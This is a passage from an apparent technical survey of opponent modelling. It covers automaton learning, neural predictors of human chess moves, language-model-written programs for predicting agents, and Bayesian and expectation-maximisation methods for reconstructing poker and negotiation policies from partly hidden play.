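Accepting a fairly small automaton instead of the smallest doesn't help much in the worst case. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1993 that if the smallest automaton has m states, no polynomial-time method can guarantee one with at most mᶜ states, for any constant c, unless all NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened this result by showing that no polynomial-time method can guarantee an automaton much smaller than one that stores the whole record.

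Those proofs allow any collection of separate records, but a player in a repeated game sees one unbroken run. Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026) proved in *Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* that the problem remains NP-complete for a single run, even when each side has only two actions. Their proof turns any graph into a run of play so that the graph's colours correspond to blocks of states. It is still unknown whether a fast method could come close to the smallest automaton for a single run.

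These are worst cases, and a computer can check every possible automaton when the number of states is very small. With two actions per player and a fixed starting state, there are only 2³ × 3⁶ = 5,832 ways to build an automaton with three states, but about 10²³ ways to build one with ten.

Learning becomes much easier if the learner can ask questions. In 1987, Angluin described a method that finds the smallest automaton in polynomial time if the learner can ask what the agent would do after a given history and whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the learner is given a history on which it fails. To find out whether two histories leave the agent in the same state, the learner asks about the same continuations after both. An opponent in a repeated game won't usually answer such questions, and the learner can't go back to round one to try a different opening.

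Mor and colleagues describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. As long as the learner follows a particular cycle of moves, both players get a reasonable payoff. One wrong move puts the learner in a chain of punishing states, which it can escape only by playing a particular random sequence of Cs and Ds. If the sequence has 20 moves, there are about a million possibilities. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner hasn't observed the information it needs.

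They also describe a class of automata that a learner can identify in polynomial time. Each uses the fewest states, grouped into the fewest blocks of identical states, needed to sustain a given pair of average payoffs. Fewer than 24Q³ of these automata have Q states, so fewer than 24,000 have ten states. The guarantee holds only if the other agent's behaviour can be described by an automaton in this class.

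### Decision trees and neural networks

A *decision tree* is a series of questions about the situation, in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. To build one, the learner tries the available questions, keeps the one that best separates the recorded actions, and repeats this within each branch. It can measure the separation by the drop in entropy. Each branch ends in a prediction, given by the frequencies of the actions recorded there. Every new situation falls into some branch, so the tree always has a prediction.

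Both "Is it raining?" and "Is it colder than 13 °C?" perfectly separate the commuter's car days from train days, but the two trees built on these questions make opposite predictions for Friday.

A *neural network* takes a situation as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of adjustable weights, and outputs a probability for each action. During training, the program uses the probability p that the network gave to the recorded action to calculate a loss, usually −log p. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Over many examples, the network in effect learns its own measure of how similar situations are.

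That learned measure can be wrong in the same way as a hand-made one. For example, two very small networks could each turn a score s into a probability of driving, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with the first using the score 8 × rain − 4 and the second using 13 − temperature. Both assign a probability of at least 95% to what the commuter did on each of the four days. For Friday, the first puts the probability of driving at 98% and the second puts it at 2%. Neither probability shows that the four days included no warm rain.

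Researchers call this *causal confusion*, where the network relies on something that merely accompanied the real cause. More data helps if it includes situations where one occurs without the other, but ten more years of cold wet days and warm dry ones would only make both networks more confident.

Researchers have used trees and neural networks to model players since at least 2000. Albrecht and Stone describe a robot-soccer system from 2009 in which one tree identified a player's last action from the change on the field, and another predicted the player's next action. Their examples of neural networks include one for poker from 2000 and AlphaGo, the Go program from 2016.

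### Predicting human chess moves

Chess is now the best-documented test of neural policy models, because the website Lichess publishes its players' games. The aim is to predict the move a person will play, which is often not the best one. The first Maia model (2020) used a separate network for each band of player ratings. *Matilda* (2026), which builds on this work, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor so far.

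*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3. For each of the 64 squares, the network takes in the piece there now and in each of the previous seven positions, along with both players' ratings. It scores every pair of starting and destination squares, then converts the scores into probabilities. The training data were fast "blitz" games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled so that all skill levels counted equally.

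The test used 884,049 positions from games played in 2022. It left out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and all positions after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. Most of the remaining positions probably did not appear in the network's training data. A typical middlegame position has 30 or more legal moves.

| Model | Adjustable weights | Uses earlier moves | Human moves predicted correctly |
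|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

The smallest Maia-3 comes within half a point of Allie with about a seventieth of the weights. Monroe and colleagues attribute much of this efficiency to building the geometry of the board into the network. For example, the network can learn that a rook on c1 is more relevant to c5 than to b3.

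All the models that use earlier moves did better than the two that don't, even though the best move in chess depends almost entirely on the current position. People form plans and follow them, so their earlier moves help to predict the next one. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) measured this effect with a network trained on slower "rapid" games. Adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, and adding the time on the clock raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2%. The player's actual move was among the network's top five predictions 91% of the time. These gains imply that the comparison model, which saw only the position, scored about 47.6%. That seems low compared with Maia-2's 52.0%, so the true gain from history may be smaller, although the two models were tested on different data.

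Monroe and colleagues also dropped moves made in severe time trouble from their training data, and Kumar S left out blitz and faster games because people choose moves differently under that much pressure. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well either model would predict moves when players are short of time.

#### From the average player to a particular one

These models predict what players of a given rating tend to do. To predict one particular player, a learner can *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on that player's games. According to *Matilda*, this raises Maia's prediction accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but takes at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games, the original model often predicts better than the fine-tuned one.

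Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, point out that playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have done so. Their method, Maia4All, first trains a network to represent each of a set of "prototype" players, who have long records, by a list of numbers. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototype. The program starts from that prototype's numbers and adjusts only those to fit the new player's games. With only 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. The prototypes serve as a strategy library whose entries the learner can adjust.

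*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) questions whether accuracy is the right measure of such a model. A person may well play different moves in the same position on different days, so even a faithful model will often predict the wrong move. In tests with models of 16 world champions, adding a search through future moves lowered accuracy but brought the overall pattern of moves closer to the champion's. Neither measure shows the payoff from acting on the predictions, and Nashed and Zilberstein found that few experiments on opponent modelling report it.

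### Programs

A program can test conditions like a decision tree and track internal states like an automaton, and a short program can cover many situations. The difficulty used to be finding the right program among all the possible ones. ROTE (*Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables*), a method by Jha and colleagues, uses a language model to write candidate programs and Bayes' rule to weight them.

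In the tests, the library held 30 programs. Each program starts with a weight equal to the probability that the language model gave to its text. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each piece of the text, so longer programs tend to start with less weight. If a program gets nothing right over 20 steps, the learner requests a replacement, at most twice. To predict an action, the learner adds up the weights of the programs that predict each action and picks the action with the highest total.

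With six possible actions and an error rate ε of 0.1, each correct output multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.1/5 = 0.02. If two programs start with equal weights, and over 20 steps one is always right while the other is wrong twice, the first ends up with (0.9/0.02)² = 45² = 2,025 times the weight of the second. Twenty steps are therefore enough to single out a program that fits well, provided the language model has written one.

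#### The tests

Jha and colleagues first tested ROTE in a simple grid world with walls and coloured blocks, where an agent can stay put, move in four directions or handle a block. They wrote ten scripts for the agent, ranging from walking back and forth to finding a green block and carrying it to a corner. The second test used Partnr, a household simulator in which a robot controlled by a language model does chores. ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools the robot would use next, such as picking something up or exploring, but not which object it would use the tool on.

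They compared ROTE with three other methods. *Behaviour cloning* trains a neural network to imitate recorded actions. AutoToM uses a language model to suggest beliefs and goals, then infers which action would follow from them. The third method simply asks a language model for the next action. ROTE was significantly more accurate than all three in both environments. The table gives the accuracy of the methods that rely on a language model, each with the model that suited it best:

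| Test | ROTE | Asking directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents on the grid, several steps ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People on the grid, several steps ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Household robot, next tool | 54% | 33% | 5% |

Picking one of the six grid actions at random would be right 17% of the time, so the two rival methods were no better than chance at predicting people several steps ahead, and ROTE was about twice as good as chance. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models, probably because these small models couldn't produce valid answers for it. This makes the comparison a poor test of goal inference in general. ROTE also depends heavily on the language model. On the scripted agents, its best result fell from 52% to 31% when a general-purpose model replaced a coding model of the same size.

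For the human data, ten people acted out the ten scripts as they understood them, without seeing the code. Another 25 people then watched 20 steps of someone's play and predicted the next five. ROTE was about as accurate as the human predictors, although they had first seen three complete examples of the agent's behaviour and ROTE saw only the 20 steps. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

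The averages also combine tasks with very different results. ROTE did better than people at predicting repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, or walking in an L shape. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol of the grid and the moves of a player with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

#### A new room

In the most direct test of unseen situations, ROTE was given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behaviour in one grid, then predicted the agent's next ten actions in a different grid, using the same programs with the same weights. It was less accurate than in the original grid but significantly more accurate than all the other methods. Programs can transfer to a new grid because their rules can refer to walls and blocks. The rule "follow the wall, and turn when you reach a corner" works in any room, while a table of counts for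 each square would need new observations.

Reusing programs also takes little computation. ROTE makes its first prediction more slowly than behaviour cloning or asking a language model directly, because it has to write and check the programs. After that it only has to run them, while the other methods based on language models must query the model at every step. In the grid world, ROTE's computing time therefore grew orders of magnitude more slowly as the number of predictions increased.

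Jha and colleagues also tested more structured versions of the method. In one, the language model first described the behaviour in words and then wrote the program from that description. This made little difference on the grid, but in the household it cut accuracy from 54% to 16%, probably because the description left out details that the program needed. In one of their examples, the model described a patrolling agent's movements as random exploration.

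Another version had the language model write out a finite automaton before writing any code. For the scripted agents, which were in fact automata, this worked about as well as free-form programs. For the household robot, accuracy with the coding model fell from 54% to 44%. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may be better to infer what an agent wants and believes when it is pursuing a goal in a home it can only partly see.

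## How is a policy reconstructed when part of the play is hidden?

To build a table of counts, the learner must know which situation each action belongs to, but in many interactions it doesn't see this. A negotiator hears "no" without learning how much the other side values the deal, and a poker player sees an opponent fold without seeing the cards. Albrecht and Stone listed policy reconstruction with partly hidden play among the field's open problems. Poker is the usual test case because its rules specify exactly what is hidden and when.

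### Kuhn poker

*Kuhn poker*, which Harold Kuhn described in 1950, uses a deck of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 into the pot and get one card, and the third card stays face down. Player one either checks or bets 1. After a bet, player two can call by matching it, or fold and give up the pot. After a check, player two can check or bet 1, and if player two bets, player one calls or folds. If nobody folds, both players show their cards in a *showdown*, and the higher card wins. After a fold, neither player sees the other's card.

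An *information set* is a group of game positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. If player two has the queen and player one bets, player one may hold the jack or the king. These two positions form one information set, so player two must use the same action probabilities in both. Player two has six information sets, one for each combination of a card and an opening move by player one.

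If both players showed their cards after every hand, the learner could keep a separate tally for each information set, and plain counting would work. Folding prevents this. Suppose the learner is player one and bluffs by betting with the jack. The other agent always calls with the king, but calls with the queen only 10% of the time. A tidy record of 200 bluffs would look like this:

| Other agent's card | Hands | Calls (card shown) | Folds (card hidden) |
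|---|---|---|---|
| King | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Queen | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The learner sees the cards in the 110 calls but not in the 90 folds. If it counts only the showdowns, the player has called with the queen ten times out of ten, so it estimates the probability of a call with the queen at 100% instead of 10%. More hands won't help, because a queen reaches a showdown after a bet only if the player calls.

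A learner with this model expects each bluff to lose 2, while checking with the jack and folding to any bet always loses 1, so it will stop bluffing. But a bluff actually wins 1 in 45% of hands and loses 2 in the other 55%, for an average of −0.65. The mistake therefore costs the learner an average of 0.35 per hand.

The folds still contain information, because the learner knows that the deck is fair. About half of the 200 hands must have been queens, and it has seen only ten of them, so the other agent must have folded most of the rest. In general, the probability of a hidden hand is a sum over the cards that the other agent could have held:

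P(fold) = ½ × P(fold | king) + ½ × P(fold | queen)

Here every king called, and these hands make up 50% of the total. The folded hands, 45% of the total, must therefore all be queens, so P(fold | queen) is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

In this game the learner could also have worked out some hidden cards by reasoning about the rules. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, point out that some folds in Kuhn poker reveal the hidden card, since no sensible player folds a king. If player two avoids such obvious mistakes, the only two unknowns are how often it bluffs with the jack and how often it calls with the queen. Even so, their learner needed about 200 hands to get close to the best possible payoff against one opponent, and several hundred against most of the others.

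The learner's own play also affects how much it sees. In Kuhn poker, player one has many equilibrium policies, all equally good against a perfect opponent. Hoehn and colleagues found that the learner got more information about the opponent when it used policies that bet more often.

### Which counter should go up?

In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) work out exactly what a learner should conclude from one hand when the other agent's card stays hidden. In their game, the other agent has a king or a jack with equal probability and makes a big or a small bet. The learner always has a queen, and either calls or folds. Suppose the learner's counts, including pseudocounts, are 10 big bets and 3 small ones with the king, and 4 big and 9 small with the jack. The other agent now makes a big bet, and the learner doesn't see the card.

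By Bayes' rule, the card was a jack with probability 4/14. If so, the estimated probability of a big bet with a jack rises from 4/13 to 5/14. If the card was a king, the estimate for the jack stays at 4/13. The new estimate is the weighted average:

4/14 × 5/14 + 10/14 × 4/13 = 0.322

This is slightly above the old estimate of 0.308. If the learner had seen a jack, the estimate would have gone up to 0.357.

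One shortcut is to divide the observed hand between the two cards, adding 10/14 of a big bet to the king's tally and 4/14 to the jack's. This gives 0.323, very close to the exact answer, and the newest methods rely on the same idea. Ganzfried and Sun warn against a different shortcut, which credits the jack with one extra hand and divides that hand between big and small bets in the old proportions, because the estimate then stays at exactly 4/13 however many hands the learner watches.

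The exact calculation soon becomes long because the player could have held either card in each hidden hand. After 50 hidden big bets and 50 hidden small ones, the formula has 51 × 51 = 2,601 terms. The number of terms also grows exponentially with the number of possible cards and actions, so the exact method is practical only for small games.

### Two early poker programs

In *Bayes' Bluff*, a 2005 conference paper later reissued online, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) approximated the Bayesian calculation by sampling. They tested it on *Leduc hold'em*, a game they designed to keep much of the strategy of real poker at a manageable size. The deck has six cards, in two suits of three. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting, a public card appears and a second round follows. Each player has hundreds of information sets.

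Their learner starts with a separate Dirichlet distribution for every information set, with two pseudocounts each for folding, calling and raising. It then works as follows:

1. Before play begins, the program draws 1,000 complete policies at random from these distributions.
2. After each hand, it updates the policies' weights by Bayes' rule. For a showdown, the probability of the hand under a policy is the product of the probabilities of the actions taken. For a hand that ended in a fold, the program adds up these products over all the cards the opponent could have held.
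3. It plays a best response to the weighted average of the 1,000 policies.

Southey and colleagues call this *Bayesian best response*. They also tried responding to the single most probable policy, and to one drawn at random according to the weights, which is called Thompson's response.

In matches of 200 hands, all three versions clearly beat Vexbot, a leading frequency-based program, at exploiting opponents drawn from the learner's own starting distribution. Southey and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most favourable test possible for a Bayesian method. Vexbot did slightly worse than the others against an equilibrium opponent, which no player can beat on average. It could form a model in which the opponent always had a winning hand, so it folded and never saw the showdowns that would have corrected the model.

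The sampled method can favour one policy too early. Against the equilibrium opponent, one of the 1,000 policies outweighed all the others within 20 hands. Twenty hands are too few to show how someone plays at hundreds of information sets, so the favoured policy may well be a poor fit.

Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ game states, so a learner will almost never see the same information set twice. Southey and colleagues therefore switched to a starting distribution designed by an expert, in which ten numbers, such as how often a player bluffs, determine the whole policy. Seeing a hand in one situation then changes the learner's predictions for many others. Over 200 hands, this learner did about as well as Vexbot and had a small advantage near the end.

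*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) models Texas hold'em opponents without using the cards shown at showdowns, so the bias from hidden folds doesn't arise. The program counts only how often the opponent takes each action after each public sequence of bets and board cards. In each situation it starts with five pseudocounts, split between the actions in the same proportions as in an approximate equilibrium. If the equilibrium raises 50% of the time and the opponent has raised 30 times out of 100, the estimated probability of a raise is (0.5 × 5 + 30) / (5 + 100), or 31%.

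The program still has to decide *which* hands the opponent raises with, and it assumes they are the strongest ones. It starts with the hands that the equilibrium strategy would raise and removes the weakest until only 31% of all hands remain. This is probably a good guess for a competent player who is a little too cautious.

After playing 1,000 hands of equilibrium play to collect data, the program began responding to its model of the opponent. It won more than a pure equilibrium program did against all seven test opponents. For example, its winnings rose from 0.55 to 1.05 small bets per hand against Tommybot, a competition entrant, and from 0.64 to 0.81 against GUS2, another entrant. All seven opponents were weak. Four followed simple rules such as "always fold", and Ganzfried and Sandholm picked the other three because they had done badly in competitions.

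The equilibrium assumption failed in one hand against the opponent that always raises. The program raised on the last betting round with a very weak hand, a ten-high. It had seen few raises at that stage, so it still assumed the opponent would follow the equilibrium strategy and fold weak hands there. The opponent raised again, as it always did, and the program lost a lot of money. Against this opponent and GUS2, the program's win rate fell for several hundred hands before recovering.

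### When more data leads to the wrong policy

A good estimation method should at least be consistent. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) defines a method as *consistent* if its model approaches the other agent's true policy as the number of rounds grows, assuming that this policy is fixed. The sampled version of Bayesian best response is not consistent, even in rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden.

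One reason is obvious. The model is always a weighted average of the sampled policies, so if the true policy lies outside the range of those averages, the model can't reach it. Ganzfried's other counterexample is more surprising, because the true policy *is* an average of the samples:

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
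| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| True policy | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.037 |

The Bayesian weights on A, B and C don't stay equal, although equal weights would give the true policy exactly. In the long run, the other agent plays each move a third of the time, so every three rounds multiply a policy's weight by roughly the product in the last column. After 30 rounds with ten of each move, A has 65.5% of the weight, C has 34.3% and B has 0.2%. After 300 rounds, A has 99.8%, so the learner is nearly certain that the other agent plays rock only 20% of the time.

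This happens because Bayes' rule treats the samples as rival explanations, each assuming that the agent has used a single policy all along. A fits best of the three, though imperfectly, and no amount of data will lead to the conclusion that the agent is using a mixture of them.

In Ganzfried's example the error is harmless, since every move earns 0 against a uniform player, but a small change makes it harmful. Suppose the other agent tosses a coin before each round to choose between B and C, so that it plays rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with probability 0.3 each. The best response is paper, which earns 0.1 per round. Over many rounds, A still fits better than B or C alone, so the weight again goes to A, a policy the other agent never uses. The best response to A is scissors, which loses 0.1 per round against the real opponent.

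In a game this small, the learner could include all three pure policies (always rock, always paper, always scissors) in its sample, which would at least make every policy an average of the samples. But in a poker game, the number of pure policies grows exponentially with the size of the game.

#### Turning the problem into a single hill

Instead of using samples, Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible policies for the most probable one given the prior and the observations. This is difficult if the unknowns are the action probabilities. When an agent acts several times in a hand, the probability of the hand is a product of unknowns, and hidden cards turn it into a sum of such products. A search may then stop at a local maximum that is not the global one.

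The remedy is to change the unknowns. For each sequence of the other agent's own actions, the learner estimates a *realisation weight*, the product of the agent's probabilities along that sequence. If the agent raises with probability 0.5 and then, after a re-raise, calls with probability 0.4, the sequence "raise, call" has a weight of 0.2. Writing y(r) for the weight of sequence r, the method maximises

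Σ (α(r) − 1) × log y(r) + Σ log(Σ q(r) × y(r))

The first sum runs over all sequences and represents the prior. The second runs over the observed hands. For each hand, the inner sum covers the sequences compatible with what the learner saw, and q(r) is the relative probability of the cards that go with each sequence. For one of the hidden folds in the bluffing example, the inner sum is half the probability of folding with a king plus half the probability of folding with a queen.

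Each inner sum is now linear in the unknowns. The logarithm of a linear expression is *concave*, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, and so is any sum of such logarithms. If every α is at least 1, the whole expression is therefore a single hill. The weights must also be consistent. In the poker example, the weights for folding, calling and raising after the re-raise must add up to 0.5, the weight of the first raise. These constraints are linear too, so they don't create extra peaks. The program repeatedly takes a step uphill and then moves to the nearest set of valid weights.

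Ganzfried calls the method FMAP, for "full maximum a posteriori", and proves that it is consistent as long as the learner keeps making observations that together determine the other agent's policy. Reaching every information set does not guarantee this if the observations still leave the cards ambiguous. Always playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee it either, because the learner may avoid situations it needs to observe.

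Ganzfried tested the methods on Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents, with 3,000 hands each. Knowing the opponent's policy would have earned an average of 0.576 per hand. By the end, FMAP reached 0.573, compared with 0.557 for Bayesian best response, 0.547 for Thompson's response and 0.537 for responding to the most probable sample. The best equilibrium policy earned only 0.173. The size of FMAP's lead doesn't mean much, because the sampling methods had only ten sampled policies, while Southey and colleagues used 1,000. The sampling methods also stopped improving after the first few hundred hands, which is better evidence because the theory predicts it.

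### Fitting a mixture of ready-made policies

*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) presents two methods, one for learners with a good strategy library and one for learners without one.

*Strategy Library Mixture Estimation* (SLME) keeps the library used in Bayesian best response but changes what the weights mean. In Bayesian best response, a weight of 0.5 on policy B means the learner is 50% sure that the agent always uses B. In SLME, it means the agent chooses a policy afresh before each *play* (one complete run of the game, such as a hand of poker) and uses B in half of them. SLME looks for the weights that make the observations most probable.

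It finds them by *expectation-maximisation*, a standard technique for data with a hidden part. Here the hidden part is which policy the agent used in each play. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current weights, calculate the probability that each policy produced each observation.
2. Set each policy's new weight to the average of its probabilities over all the plays.

The agent that tosses a coin between B and C makes a good example. Suppose it has played 40 rocks, 30 papers and 30 scissors, and the learner starts with a weight of 1/3 on each policy. The probability that B produced a given rock is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 0.6. The full set looks like this:

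| Observed move | Times | From A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 40 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Paper | 30 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Scissors | 30 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| New weight (average) | | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

For B, the average is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.36. The mixture now plays rock 34.4% of the time, paper 33.2% and scissors 32.4%, so paper is already the best response. The weights get closer to their true values of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 with each repetition of the two steps.

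The only change when cards are hidden is that the probability of an observation under each policy becomes a sum over the possible cards, as in the method of Southey and colleagues. The program calculates these sums once and reuses them at every step. Nguyen and colleagues also show that, with M policies in the library, the average log likelihood per play is within log M / (k + 1) of its maximum after k steps of fitting. For 48 policies, 400 steps are enough to bring this gap below 0.01.

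### Rebuilding only the relevant part of a policy

If there is no suitable library, the learner has to estimate the action probabilities directly. FMAP does this for every information set in the game, including those that none of the recorded plays could have reached. *Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction* (OISR) first lists every hidden history compatible with the record, and keeps only the information sets that appear in at least one of them. It leaves the other information sets at the prior's most probable values, which in the tests were equal probabilities for all actions. The most probable policy for the whole game would have the same values there, because the record contains no data about those information sets.

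For the information sets it keeps, OISR also uses expectation-maximisation, with the hidden cards as the missing part. In the record of 200 bluffs, the learner saw 100 calls with a king, 10 calls with a queen and 90 folds. Suppose it starts by assuming that the agent folds each card half the time:

1. Under this assumption, each hidden fold is equally likely to be a king or a queen, so the program adds 45 folds to each tally.
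2. The new fold probabilities are 45/55 = 0.82 for the queen and 45/145 = 0.31 for the king.
3. With these values, a hidden fold is a queen with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.31) = 0.725. The program therefore splits the 90 folds into about 65 queens and 25 kings.
4. The fold probabilities become 0.87 and 0.20.

The next round gives 0.88 and 0.14, and the values gradually approach the true ones, 0.9 and 0. The real method also adds pseudocounts to the tallies. To guarantee that the fitting has a single maximum and reaches it, Nguyen and colleagues require larger pseudocounts for early decisions. The pseudocounts for an action must at least equal the total for all the information sets that could come next.

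Neither SLME nor OISR uses the other agent's payoffs, so the program did not need the information that folding a king is a bad move. This is convenient in a negotiation, where the learner usually doesn't know the other agent's payoffs.

### Policies that no observation can tell apart

Sometimes no record of play, however long, can determine the policy. If an agent never raises in the first round, nobody can find out what it would have done after raising. Nguyen and colleagues call two policies *observationally equivalent* if they give the same probability to everything the learner could observe, whatever the learner does.

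They assume that the learner sees its own payoff after each play. This ensures that equivalent policies also have the same best responses. In Ganzfried and Sun's game, suppose one agent makes a big bet with 90% of its kings and 30% of its jacks, and another does the reverse. Both bet big 60% of the time. With a big bet of 10 and a pot of 2, calling loses an average of 5.5 against the first agent and wins 5.5 against the second. A learner that calls occasionally and sees its payoffs can soon tell these agents apart, which it could never do from the bets alone.

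A learner therefore needs only a policy that is observationally equivalent to the opponent's true policy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that OISR's model approaches such a policy for any fixed opponent. SLME's model does so if the opponent is *representable*, meaning that its policy is equivalent to some mixture of the policies in the library. In both cases, *regret*, the payoff lost by acting on the model instead of the true policy, shrinks to zero. These guarantees require the learner to explore enough that each sequence of its own actions keeps a minimum average probability over time.

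### The tests in poker and negotiation

Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on Leduc hold'em and on *Deal or No Deal*, a negotiation game in which two players divide up a set of items. There are three kinds of item, and each player privately values one kind most. The players take turns making up to three proposals in total, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The small version has one item of each kind, and the large version has two of each. The opponent has 468 information sets in Leduc and, if the learner moves first, 59,130 in the large negotiation game.

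The library held 48 policies for Leduc and 60 for each negotiation game. There were three classes of opponent:

- A *library member* always used one policy from the library.
- A *library mixture* drew one of up to 32 library policies before each play (up to 24 in the negotiation games).
- An *unrepresentable* opponent had random action probabilities at every information set. Nguyen and colleagues checked mathematically that no mixture of the library was equivalent to any of these policies.

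They measured *normalised regret*, which is the learner's regret divided by that of a learner who assumes the opponent chooses uniformly at random. A score of 0 means the learner responded perfectly, and 1 means its model was no more useful than assuming random play. To compare games of different sizes, they divided the number of plays by the number of the opponent's information sets. In Leduc, 0.01 plays per information set means five hands, and 100 means 46,800.

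In the first set of tests, all methods learned from the same recorded plays, in which the learner had moved at random:

| Method | Library members | Library mixtures | Unrepresentable opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian best response over the library | Below 0.07 with 0.01 plays per information set | Between 0.07 and 0.15 with any amount of data | About 1 or worse with any amount of data |
| SLME | Below 0.07 with 0.1 plays, below 0.01 with 1 | Below 0.07 with 0.1 plays, below 0.01 with 1 | About 1 or worse with any amount of data |
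| OISR | Below 0.07 only with 10 or 100 plays | Below 0.07 only with 10 or 100 plays | 0.021 to 0.058 with 100 plays |
| FMAP (not run on the large game) | Below 0.07 only with 10 or 100 plays | Below 0.07 only with 10 or 100 plays | 0.022 and 0.040 with 100 plays |

A suitable library of policies greatly reduces the amount of data needed. SLME needed about 47 hands of Leduc to do what took OISR and FMAP thousands. Bayesian best response was even faster when the opponent used a single policy from the library, but it stopped improving against mixtures, as one would expect from Ganzfried's counterexample.

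When the library didn't cover the opponent's policy, neither library method learned anything useful, even from 100 plays per information set. Uniform play is a harder benchmark to beat here than it looks, because these policies were random draws centred on it, which makes it the best possible guess before seeing any data. But OISR's error was far below the benchmark's, so the record did contain useful information that the library methods couldn't represent.

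These opponents are extreme cases. The representable ones came from the learner's own library, and the unrepresentable ones had a separate, randomly chosen habit at every information set. A real negotiator probably falls in between, using a tactic similar but not identical to a familiar one. The tests don't show how quickly SLME's advantage disappears as opponents become less like those in the library.

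OISR was also compared with an older expectation-maximisation method by Richard Mealing and Jonathan Shapiro, which goes through the record only once. The older method sometimes beat OISR in the negotiation games when data were scarce, but OISR had lower regret in all three games with 100 plays per information set.

Models with similar regret can also differ in how well they predict. Against representable opponents, SLME's responses were almost perfect with one play per information set, but its predictions kept getting more accurate. With 100 times as much data, the difference between the predicted and true distributions of observations (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 55 to 94 times smaller.

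OISR's performance also depends on the strength of its prior. With five hands of Leduc, every prior strength gave a normalised regret close to 1. With 46,800 hands, the default prior gave an average of 0.039 over the three classes of opponent, while priors at least 100 times weaker gave about 0.020. The default prior therefore kept the model too close to uniform play when there was plenty of data.

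#### Fitting times

OISR matched FMAP's accuracy and was on average 269 times faster when the learner moved first and 32 times faster when it moved second. The advantage grew with the size of the game. With 100 plays per information set and the learner moving first, OISR was 7 times faster in Leduc and 2,445 times faster in the small negotiation game, where FMAP took an average of 9.3 hours per fit. In the large negotiation game, some early FMAP runs had not finished after six days, so Nguyen and colleagues left out that comparison. They used their own implementation of FMAP, and another might be faster.

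Much of OISR's advantage comes from ignoring unreachable parts of the game, so the advantage shrinks as more plays are observed. When the learner moved first, OISR had to consider less than 1% of the opponent's action sequences with 0.01 plays per information set, 19% with one play and 80% with 100.

SLME was about 20 times slower than Bayesian best response, which only has to update each weight once per play. It also slowed down badly on long records. With 100 plays per information set in the large negotiation game, or about 5.9 million negotiations, SLME took an average of 19.9 hours, while OISR took 18 minutes. But SLME rarely needs that much data. If the library suits the opponent, SLME's responses are nearly perfect with a hundredth as many plays, and if it doesn't, the extra data don't help.

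#### Learning while playing

In the second set of tests, the learner played 4,680 hands of Leduc, refitting its model and switching to the new best response after every hand. SLME's normalised regret against representable opponents fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against unrepresentable opponents, normalised regret over the whole match averaged 0.49 for OISR and 0.54 for FMAP. The other methods had regrets between 1.6 and 3.9, worse than if they had assumed random play throughout.

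A learner that always plays its current best response may not explore enough for the guarantees to apply. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested a version of OISR that played uniformly at random with probability 0.1 at each decision. This version explored enough, but its average regret against unrepresentable opponents was 1.4, compared with 0.49 without the random play. Random moves lose a lot in poker, and over 4,680 hands, whatever the learner discovered through them did not make up for those losses.

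## How is a utility function inferred from observed actions?

Utility reconstruction infers what the other agent wants from its recorded choices, which the policy models described so far leave out. The learner first chooses a form for the utility function, usually a weighted sum of features, and a rule that connects utility to action, such as "the agent always takes the option with the highest utility". It then finds the weights that best explain the recorded choices under that rule and uses them to predict the agent's next choice.

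For example, suppose a supplier wants to know which deals a customer will prefer. Each deal has two features, price and speed of delivery, both scored from 0 (worst for the customer) to 1 (best). The utility of a deal is

u = w × price + (1 − w) × speed

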